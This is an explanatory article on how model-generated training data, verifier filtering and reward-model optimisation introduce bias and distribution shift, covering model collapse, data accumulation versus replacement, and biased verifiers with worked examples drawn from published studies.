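# Bias and distribution shift from model-generated training data and reward-model optimisation

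## How model-generated data is made, selected and used

Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and for most of their short history people wrote nearly all of that text. Developers now also train models on text, code and images that other models produced. This material is usually called synthetic data, which *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) defines as data that an algorithm or a generative model makes to mimic the characteristics of real data. A program, a model or a person often discards part of the output before training. What the new model learns therefore depends on what the older model tends to write and on which outputs are kept. Either can introduce a consistent bias, which can grow if the new model goes on to write data for its successor.

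### One cycle

The cycle starts with prompts. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which describes six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), had no large stock of programming problems, and repeatedly asking a model for new ones tends to produce similar problems. So the team randomly combined one of 1,304 reference implementations of algorithms, a snippet of real code, and settings for difficulty, style and field of application. The generator, meaning the model whose outputs become training data, was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It turned these combinations into 259 million tasks and then wrote solutions.

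Developers then select outputs with a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects an output. The simplest kind is a short program. For one part of its data, the K2 Team asked for essays, emails and similar texts under constraints such as a word limit or a required keyword, and used code to keep only the responses that met every constraint. Many qualities are hard to check with code, so developers use a judge, which is a language model acting as the verifier. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind. NVIDIA wanted more text in Indian languages, so it used the model Gemma-4-31B-it to translate English documents into twelve of them. The same model then compared each translation with its source and scored it from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept translations that scored 75 or above. The model rewrote the others, using the errors it had found, and checked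 them once more before they could enter the corpus. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model judging its own translations may favour them.

The developer then trains a model on the remaining outputs, and that model can generate the next round of data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that produced synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. Outputs also reach later models less deliberately, when people publish them on the web and a crawler collects the pages.

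Some developers leave much of their data unverified. The K2 Team did not check most of its synthetic mathematics against reference answers, and did not run the code its generator wrote. It reasons that a long solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of correct tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), while an error such as 2+2=5 spoils only one. Discarding the whole document would lose the good tokens and make the data less varied. This argument is reasonable if the errors are scattered, but if the generator makes the same error whenever it meets a certain kind of problem, the new model learns that error.

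### Three uses of a score

A verifier may return a yes or no, or it may return a number. Numbers for open-ended answers often come from a reward model, which developers fit to pairwise comparisons. People, or a judge, see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. The reward model assigns each answer a score r, and the usual assumption is that only the difference between the scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

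Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance that it is preferred is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

The mildest use of a score is to filter data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The developer keeps the outputs that meet a threshold score and trains on them. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, call this loop "generate-verify-retrain". An output that barely passes counts as much in training as an excellent one.

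In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n answers to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This always returns an answer, even if all n are bad, whereas a threshold can reject every answer to a hard prompt. The method needs no training, though developers can train on the selected answers afterwards. NVIDIA's engineers used a related method, running several attempts at a task in parallel and having the model verify its own work. The success rate on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 24.6% to 34.5%.

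Reinforcement learning ties the score most closely to the model. The model in training, called the policy, produces outputs, receives scores, and is updated so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The updated policy then produces new outputs, so the score influences the data throughout training, and any flaw in the score can affect the model repeatedly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score normally comes from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite or a known answer. RLVR is now used well beyond mathematics. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained on 21 environments and 37 datasets, covering areas including code, science, tool use and safety. The later Nemotron 3.5 Super was trained with both RLVR and RLHF.

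Yi and colleagues also note that filtering can aim to reproduce the spread of real data, whereas reinforcement learning aims to maximise reward, and a policy that achieves the highest reward need not reproduce that spread.

### What selection does to the data

Write p(x) for the probability that the generator produces output x, and a(x) for the chance that the verifier accepts it. The outputs that survive then follow the accepted distribution

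q(x) = p(x) a(x) / Z

where Z, the sum of p(x) a(x) over all outputs, is the overall acceptance rate. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Now let t(x) be the target, the mix of outputs that the developer wants. Setting q equal to t and solving for a gives

a(x) = Z t(x) / p(x)

The filtered data match the target distribution only if the verifier accepts each output at a rate proportional to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the generator, p(x). If the generator never produces some kind of output that the target contains, p(x) is zero for that output and filtering cannot add it.

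Even a verifier that always judges correctness accurately usually fails this condition. Suppose a generator solves a mathematics problem by a familiar method 60% of the time, solves it by an unusual but valid method 10% of the time, and gets it wrong 30% of the time. After a perfect check removes the wrong answers, the familiar method makes up 86% of the data and the unusual one 14%, the same six-to-one ratio as before. To get equal shares, a developer would need a verifier that accepts every unusual solution but only one in six familiar ones. Developers don't build correctness checks this way, and they would need to know both p and t to set the acceptance rates.

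The chance of acceptance can also depend on properties the developer did not intend to select for. The K2 Team dropped mathematics solutions that had not finished within 15,500 tokens. Questions about whether a large number is prime, or what its prime factors are, made up 4% of the problems but 59% of the overlong outputs from one of the two generators and 70% from the other, so the length limit disproportionately removed solutions to these questions.

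If the new model learns q perfectly and the same filter runs again, the next accepted distribution is proportional to p(x) a(x)², and each further round adds another factor of a(x). If one output is twice as likely to pass the filter as another, its probability relative to the other doubles each round.

Bias is error in a consistent direction, which more data of the same kind does not remove. For example, 73% of the programming tasks that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for the K2 Team ended with "Good luck!", and generating more tasks the same way would not have fixed this. The team removed the phrase. Variance is error that changes from sample to sample and averages out, as when a judge gives the same essay 70 one day and 80 the next. Yi and colleagues separate the two in linear regression, a simple statistical model. The error from random variation in the synthetic samples is inversely proportional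 to the number of samples. The rest depends on the accuracy of the verifier and the quality of the starting model, and more synthetic data does not remove it. In their analysis, filtering lowers variance but may add bias.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained or tested on and the data it must handle. For example, a model that learned Hindi from translated English web pages encounters this shift when people write to it in Hindi about their own lives.

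KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For the accepted distribution and the generator it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the mathematics example, every accepted answer became 1/0.7 times as probable as before, so the divergence is log(1/0.7), about 0.36. A filter that keeps one output in a hundred gives a divergence of log 100, about 4.6. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal policy is proportional to p(x) e^(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the score. This is the formula for the accepted distribution with e^(r(x)/β) in place of the probability of acceptance. The smaller β is, the more the score changes the policy.

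### How much of it there is

Developers of open models publish the fullest figures. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, which gives a model most of its knowledge, the K2 Team used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and four of its models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports a pre-training run of 20 trillion tokens, with web data making up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second. Those percentages combine three categories of quality-filtered pages with two categories of synthetic pages, so synthetic pages made up a smaller share. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses an intermediate category, semi-synthetic data, for augmented web pages and for model-written or corrected solutions to existing problems. *It's All Training* (2026) describes an entirely synthetic corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, though its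 models are small.

These totals can overstate how much generated text a developer trains on. NVIDIA generated about 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, but the training stage they were made for used at most 10 billion tokens of Indian-language text, synthetic and natural combined. Most of the corpus is available to other developers, who do train on such releases. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) came from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collection. NVIDIA produces part of its data with Alibaba's Qwen models, so text from one company's model can pass through a second company's dataset into a third company's model.

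The leading closed laboratories disclose much less. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In its summary, OpenAI confirms that it used synthetic text, images, video and audio. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms the use of synthetic text and images, some of them generated by Anthropic models that are not on the market. Neither company says how much synthetic data it used. AIAL's tracker of these summaries, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives both a D+ for usefulness.

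Accidental use is harder to measure, because someone first has to work out which web pages a model wrote. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center ran an AI-text detector over English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. The share was 35% among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The 35% figure is based only on the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date, and Pew acknowledges that these are not a random subset. However, in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found the same share among newly published websites, using data from the Internet Archive.

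Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate a much higher share for the web as a whole, at about 24% of pages in all languages in August 2026 and 32.8% of English-only pages. Like Pew, they started from Common Crawl and used the same open detector, adding a second one for English, so the gap between 10% and 32.8% comes mostly from how the two groups count. Pew reports the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text, corrected for the detectors' false alarms and misses, and reweighted the sample to match the full archive. Their figure is the better estimate if their error rates are right, but those rates come partly from benchmark texts that may not resemble the web of 2026. Both groups find that the share is rising faster than before. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by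 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

OpenAI and Anthropic both list Common Crawl among their sources. Developers filter crawled pages heavily, and AI text is most common on the sites with the fewest important links (27.5% of pages, against 11.6% on the most central sites), so the synthetic share of the web text used to train their models may not be a quarter. How much AI text gets through the filters is unknown.

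### Why developers use it

Developers most often cite scarcity as the reason for using model-generated data. OpenAI mentions domains, languages, tasks and formats for which specialised data is comparatively scarce, and NVIDIA used translation because some Indian languages have little natural text. English text can also run short. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on more than 30 trillion tokens. Strict quality filtering meant repeating the same good documents too often, so the developers had models rephrase text at scale.

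Synthetic data is also cheap. Nadăs and colleagues cite a comparison using GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Labelling 3,000 film-review sentences as positive or negative took people about 1,000 minutes and cost at least $221, while GPT-3 produced as many labelled examples in 46 minutes for $14.37. The quality of the synthetic data was worse at that time. A classifier reached 88% accuracy when trained on the 3,000 human-labelled sentences and 76% when trained on 6,000 from GPT-3. Privacy is another motive, since a hospital could train a model on clinical notes about invented patients.

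Model-generated data often improves test scores. NVIDIA tested several synthetic datasets by adding them to a late stretch of pre-training. Legal material raised the average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7, and a collection of synthetic questions and answers raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9. Both gains are large, but NVIDIA had used the training portions of many public datasets as seeds for the questions, partly to capture their task structure and answer format, so some of the GPQA gain may come from practice at that kind of test. The average mathematics score rose only from 87.6 to 87.9.

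How much synthetic data helps also depends on how much real data the developer already has. In the text-classification studies that Nadăs and colleagues survey, adding 100 generated examples to 100 real ones improved results by 3 to 26 percentage points. With 1,000 real examples, the improvement was below 5 points, and on some tasks there was none.

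## What is lost when a model learns from unfiltered model outputs

If a verifier accepts every output, a(x) is 1 for every x and the accepted distribution is the generator's own, so any gap between it and the distribution of real data comes from the generator. Researchers have mostly studied this case as model collapse, the loss of quality or variety when models repeatedly train on model outputs. Errors arise because samples are finite, because a model cannot represent or learn everything in its data, and because decoding settings favour likely outputs.

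### Finite samples

Suppose an item, such as a rare surname, has a probability of 0.1%. The chance that 1,000 independent samples all miss it is

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model copies the frequencies in its sample, a missing item gets probability zero and cannot appear in any later sample. An item that survives one round can still be lost in the next, and the probability of losing an item within ten rounds is about 84%. A larger sample only shifts the problem to rarer items. 100,000 samples will almost certainly include this surname but will often miss one that is a hundred times rarer.

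Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that this copying process must end with a single item repeated for ever. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show that the expected number of rounds before this happens is proportional to the sample size times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. Rare items can vanish much sooner. An item expected once per sample has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, however large the sample is.

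Variety also shrinks in continuous data. Suppose a model is a normal distribution, refitted each round to 100 of its own samples by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since that mean moves towards whatever points happened to turn up, the result is too small on average, by a factor of (n−1)/n. With n = 100 the expected variance falls by 1% a round, and after 100 rounds it is

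0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

of the original. A typical run does worse. Half of all runs end below about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull the average up.

Dividing by n−1 instead of n when estimating the variance removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves that with a fixed sample size the variance still goes to zero with probability one. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves only 99% of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average constant. Ott finds that preventing this collapse requires the sample size to grow faster than linearly from round to round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for judging single runs,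 because developers don't train many parallel lines of language models and average them.

### Limits of the model and its decoding settings

Some errors remain even with unlimited data. Suppose real data form two equal clusters centred on −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is a single normal distribution. The best fit peaks at zero, where its density is about 28 times the true density. As Shumailov and colleagues point out, this error on its own happens only once, because refitting a normal distribution to unlimited samples from a normal distribution changes nothing. They also list errors from the learning procedure, such as bias in the optimiser or training objective, which can recur in each generation.

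Language models forget less than the copying model above because they generalise and give every token some probability. Decoding settings, which control how tokens are chosen from those probabilities, can undo this. Sampling at temperature 1 uses the probabilities as they are. A temperature T raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales, so at T = 0.5 a choice between 90% and 10% becomes one between 98.8% and 1.2%. Top-p sampling, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, usually 0.9 to 0.95, and gives the rest zero probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and beam search looks for the most likely whole sequence. All of these except sampling at temperature 1 introduce bias, which a larger sample does not remove.

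Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared decoding settings over ten generations of training on purely synthetic text. Greedy decoding and beam search did the most damage, and the damage appeared early. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 produced the most repetitive text by the tenth generation, with diversity down 70% in both models tested.

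### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with a paper in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next model on the results. They continued to a ninth generation and ran the experiment five times.

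The experiment measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When none of the original data was kept, the paper reports that later generations lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The damage was minor when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data.

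The later models wrote more text that the first model considered highly probable, but also some that the first model would never have written. Given a passage on English church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much lower variance.

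The experiment shows that the loop can do harm, but it is weak evidence of how fast it does so in other settings. The model, OPT-125m, was tiny by today's standards, and it generated text with five-way beam search, which discards unlikely continuations, so the results combine sampling error with a strong decoding bias. Even the later generations predicted the articles far better than the model had before fine-tuning.

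In some other experiments, a software fault exaggerated the speed of collapse. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, studied vLLM, a program for running language models. With a fixed random seed, it gave every request in a batch the same random draws and repeated them in every generation, so sampling kept favouring the same tokens. In seven models, the share of distinct four-token sequences fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 by the third generation. In the two models where Liu and Han changed the seed each generation, the share stayed near its starting value of 0.98. They found signs of the same fault in data released from a peer-reviewed study.

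### Replacing data and accumulating it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, raised a different objection to the early experiments, that each generation's outputs replaced all earlier data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was synthetic. After each generation they sampled a new dataset of the same size, and either discarded the old data or added the new data to it.

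When model outputs replaced the earlier training data, error on held-out stories rose at every model size, but when they were added to the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. The larger training sets do not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but fully synthetic sets still got worse, though more slowly. A model that generates molecular structures gave similar results. For an image model trained on faces, however, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces no longer had glasses or other accessories.

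Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. In each round, a model is fitted to labels that the previous model produced, plus fresh random noise. Let E₁ be the expected error after the first round, which uses real data. After n rounds the expected error is

replacement: E₁ × n

accumulation: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When new data is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its noise therefore moves the estimate by 1/i as much, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. After 100 rounds, accumulation has multiplied the squared error by 1.63, while replacement has multiplied it by 100.

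The same sum shows why accumulation never corrects the original error. Its first term, the error from the original real sample, stays at full size in every round because all later batches come from models that already contain this error and reproduce it. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, similarly prove that for normal distributions, if no new real data arrive, the expected squared error of the estimated mean never falls below its first-round value and never exceeds twice that value. In their simulation, which started from 20 real samples and added 10 synthetic ones a round, the error rose by 74%. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that the error eventually rises every round towards a finite limit. Correcting the error requires fresh real data or a verifier with information the generator lacks.

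The bound on error from accumulated data also assumes that each round's noise averages out. If a decoding setting shifts every batch in the same direction, the shifts add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows slowly but without limit. Experiments only partly agree with this. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026), a small language model trained on accumulated data got worse about 90 times faster at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1, where it barely changed. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation limited the error even at a temperature of 0.3. The experiments used different models and data, and neither settles how much low-temperature text a growing dataset can include before models trained on it degrade.

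Ott's thesis extends the comparison from averages to single runs. When new data replace the old, the regression error grows without limit with probability one (given at least three input variables), and the variance of the refitted normal distribution goes to zero. When data accumulate, the regression estimates converge and the variance stays above zero.

### Several models feeding one another

These results concern a model that trains on its own outputs, but text on the web comes from many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's outputs. The network can also include stable sources, which are real data or models that no longer change. In each round, every other model retrains on fresh data from whatever has an arrow pointing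 to it.

The long-run outcome provably depends on which models supply training data to which others. If a group of models train only on one another, with no data reaching them from a stable source, their errors accumulate just as they do for a single model under replacement. Any model that takes a fixed share of its data from the group, directly or through intermediaries, collapses too.

In one example, three models train on one another's outputs, and a fourth trains on real data plus the outputs of one of the three. The fourth collapses even if most of its training data is real. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can still avoid collapse, provided that every chain of sources behind it leads back to a stable source.

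A single connection between models can determine whether they collapse. Wu and colleagues describe a frozen model that supplies training data to four others, none of which collapses. If the frozen model starts to train on the outputs of one of them, all five collapse, even though one of the five also receives real data.

The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many rounds, with each round's data replacing the last, so it doesn't predict how soon a real model would degrade. It does show that the risk depends on the history of the synthetic data in a developer's training set, as well as on the share of real data. That history can be hard to trace, for instance when a developer trains on NVIDIA's public datasets.

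### What counts as collapse

The dispute over model collapse is partly about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers. Three define collapse by the average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or a rise without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: variance disappears, whole clusters of data vanish or merge, rare cases vanish, or the model produces things that the real data never contained. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

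Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In a 2023 experiment with generated faces, Alemohammad and colleagues found that an error measure doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence against collapse because it had stopped rising. Wu and colleagues use a stricter comparison, with a model trained on the same amount of real data. Accumulating generated data without adding new real data fails this test, because the error levels off while that of the model trained on real data keeps falling.

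Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the early experiments were unrealistic. Developers do not discard existing web data after training a model, and their datasets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. But developers train on only part of their data, so a limited sample from a growing pool models their practice more closely. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error appears to stabilise in that setting, though they knew of no proof. Their argument concerns pre-training as a whole, and a developer who relies mostly on one generator's text for a language or subject with little data comes closer to the harmful case in that area.

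Based on this evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare data, but they don't expect a catastrophic rise in average error. They say nobody knows how much will be lost or how quickly. Average error is a poor measure of this loss because a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the text could disappear from a model's outputs with hardly any effect on the average.

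## How an accept-or-reject filter shifts the data

Suppose that 10% of the questions a developer wants to train on are rare ones, such as questions about the law of a small country. The generator answers 90% of the common questions correctly and 60% of the rare ones. The verifier accepts 95% of correct answers to common questions but only 50% of correct answers to rare ones, and it accepts 5% of wrong answers of either kind. For 1,000 questions with one answer each, the expected numbers are:

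| | Common | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| Wrong answers | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Correct and accepted | 769.5 | 30 | 799.5 |
| Wrong and accepted | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| All accepted | 774 | 32 | 806 |

Filtering raises the share of correct answers from 87% to 99.2% (799.5 out of 806). It also cuts the share of rare questions from 10% to 4.0% (32 out of 806), because the verifier accepts 86% of all answers to common questions and only 32% of those to rare ones. Now suppose that the next generator writes questions in the same proportions as the accepted data, and that all the error rates stay the same. Per 1,000 answers, three rounds look like this:

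| Round | Rare share before | Common accepted | Rare accepted | Rare share after | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 774.0 | 32.0 | 4.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 825.9 | 12.7 | 1.5% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 847.0 | 4.8 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The last column rises only because the harder questions are disappearing. A developer who checked a random sample of the accepted data for correctness would see a small improvement each round.

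About half of the loss comes from the verifier rejecting correct answers (false negatives). With a perfect verifier, the rare share would still fall in the first round, but only to 6.9% (60 out of 870), because the generator gets rare questions right less often than common ones.

Many developers sample several answers to each question on a fixed list instead of letting the model choose the questions, but the accepted answers still become unbalanced. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) had a model that handles images and text attempt 7,980 mathematics problems. They kept the solutions whose final answer matched the known one, retrained the model on them, and repeated this for five rounds. The problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of the accepted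 solutions and the hardest was nearly absent. Problems that the model always solved took up more of the data each round. Accepted solutions to the hardest problems also became 56.5% shorter, averaging 136 tokens, and by the fifth round they were shorter than the solutions to easy ones. Accuracy rose quickly at first and then stalled. *Better, Faster* (2026) likewise finds that when reasoning models generate their own training data, most of the accepted solutions come from simple questions.

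### A verifier with a mistaken idea of the truth

In the example the verifier changes which questions survive. It can also change the answers, if it consistently prefers answers that are slightly off. Yi and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, analyse this second effect in linear regression. Real data follow

y = xᵀθ* + ξ

where x is a list of inputs, θ* holds the true coefficients and ξ is random noise. The developer estimates the coefficients from n₀ real data points and uses the fitted model to generate synthetic ones. The verifier has coefficients of its own, θ_c, and accepts a synthetic point if

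|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and σ_c is an allowance for noise. Yi and colleagues call θ_c the verifier's knowledge centre. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*. Its selectivity depends on r, and it rejects more points when r is smaller. The developer sees only a yes or no for each point, not θ_c or r.

After one round of generating, filtering and refitting, the expected squared error has three parts:

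error = synthetic variance + verification variance + verification bias

Synthetic variance is the random error that shrinks as the number of accepted samples grows. Verification variance is the random error remaining from the original real sample. Verification bias is the squared distance between the truth and the average new estimate, and it arises when the verifier's centre is misplaced.

The proof reduces the problem to estimating a single mean, which makes it easier to see why one round can help. Suppose the true mean is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts values between −1 and 1. If the real sample averages 0.2, the generator produces values centred on 0.2, and the filter removes more values above 1 than below −1. The remaining values average about 0.06. This estimate is better because the verifier's interval contains information about the true mean that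 the real sample lacks.

If the interval is centred on the truth and many samples are accepted, one round multiplies the squared error by about m², where m is the variance of the accepted values divided by the variance of the unfiltered ones. This ratio is always below 1. For the interval from −1 to 1, it is 0.29, so the round removes more than 90% of the squared error. An off-centre interval adds the bias term, which neither more real data nor more synthetic data reduces. Filtering is therefore most useful when the real sample is small and the verifier is nearly right. If the generator is already accurate, a slightly biased verifier can make it worse.

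Yi and colleagues checked this in simulations with eight coefficients, 100 real samples and 800 synthetic ones. One round reduced the error when the verifier's bias was small and increased it when the bias was large, in close agreement with the formula.

### Why many rounds end at the verifier's centre

Take the same true mean of 0, but let the verifier accept values from −0.9 to 1.1, so that its centre is 0.1. The real sample happened to average −0.3. With unlimited accepted samples in every round, the estimate moves as follows:

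−0.30 → −0.02 → 0.07 → 0.09 → 0.10

The first round removes nearly all of the error. The later rounds bring a third of it back, with the opposite sign.

The generator's values are spread symmetrically around its current estimate. If the verifier's interval is centred above that estimate, the filter cuts more from the lower tail than from the upper one, and the mean of the accepted values moves up. If the interval is centred below it, the mean moves down. It stays put only when the two cuts are equal, which happens when the estimate sits exactly at the centre of the interval. The true mean plays no part in this step. It influenced the original real sample, and therefore the starting estimate, but every round shrinks the influence of the starting estimate. Yi and colleagues prove that after k rounds

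expected squared distance from the centre ≤ ρ²ᵏ × (its starting value) + sampling noise

where ρ is a constant below 1. The noise term goes to zero if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. Without a filter there is no such shrinking, so nothing pulls the estimate towards any particular value and the random errors simply build up.

The verifier's selectivity affects only ρ. For an interval extending 1 either side of its centre, ρ is about 0.29, and the distance from the centre falls below 1% of its starting value in four rounds. For an interval extending 2 either side, ρ is about 0.77, and the same reduction takes about 18 rounds. Both end at the same place because changing an interval's width does not move its centre, so making a biased verifier stricter only gets the model to the wrong answer sooner.

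The long-run result depends on the verifier's bias. An unbiased verifier leads the estimate to the truth, although this takes more than one round even with unlimited samples. A small bias gives early gains that level off or reverse, and a large bias makes the estimate worse. Yi and colleagues also consider a filter with an upper limit but no lower one. Such a filter has no centre, and they prove that the estimate eventually falls below any given value.

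### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator, a variational autoencoder, on only 500 real images. In each round, a second network scored the generated digits by how likely they were to be real, and they trained the next generator on the top 10% for each digit. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where a lower score means the generated images are statistically closer to real ones. After 40 rounds, the best model reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without a filter made the images much worse.

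The generator started from 500 images, but the verifier behind the strongest results had been trained on 60,000 real images. Much of the generator's improvement came from information in those 60,000 images, passed on through the choice of which digits to keep. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and with the weakest ones the generator stopped improving early or produced worse images. When the generator also started from all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but did not improve on the starting model.

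Yi and colleagues also tracked a loss based on how probable real test images are under the model, where lower is again better. As the theory predicts, it improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. It ended at about 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92 for the model trained on all the real data. Whether the synthetic data grew by 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images a round affected the speed of the early gains but hardly changed the end point. FID kept improving while this loss rose, so a developer who watched only FID would have missed the reversal. The verifier selected for sharp, realistic-looking digits and, according to Yi and colleagues, disproportionately rejected shapes that were hard for the generator to produce.

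For text, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on an eighth of XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The model then summarised the articles in the training set, and the filter kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones, as measured by ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 1. Over 15 rounds, the model trained with the filter improved and then levelled off, while the one trained without it fluctuated around its starting score. The gain was small, since all the plotted scores lie between 0.145 and 0.165.

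This verifier used the true reference summaries, including those for the seven-eighths of articles the generator had not been fine-tuned on. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can bring accurate outside information into a model. It doesn't test what happens when the filter is a biased judge.

### Why other analyses reach different conclusions

Yi and colleagues make two assumptions that prevent their theory from describing the loss of rare questions. The first is that each direction of the input has the same number of accepted samples after filtering, so no kind of question can become scarce. The second is that the noise level is fixed, so the generator's outputs can't become less varied from round to round.

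Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, drop the first assumption and draw the inputs at random. Their verifier knows the true coefficients and accepts any answer within a set distance of the truth. Even so, when the developer retrains only some of the coefficients, the error first falls and then rises as the threshold tightens. This is partly because fewer samples remain, and partly because the filter tends to keep the questions that the generator already answers well, particularly when its answers vary little. With no random variation, every accepted answer lies on the generator's fitted line, so refitting gives back the same line. Some randomness in generation is therefore useful, because it produces a few answers that are better than the generator's usual one. Yi and colleagues also tried random inputs in a simulation, and the estimates still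 moved towards the verifier's centre.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, drop the second assumption. In their model, each generation re-estimates its variance as well as its mean, and each round adds only the outputs nearest to a target to the dataset. They prove that the mean converges to the target and the variance goes to zero, even though all earlier data stay in the dataset. Accumulating unfiltered outputs would keep the variance above zero.

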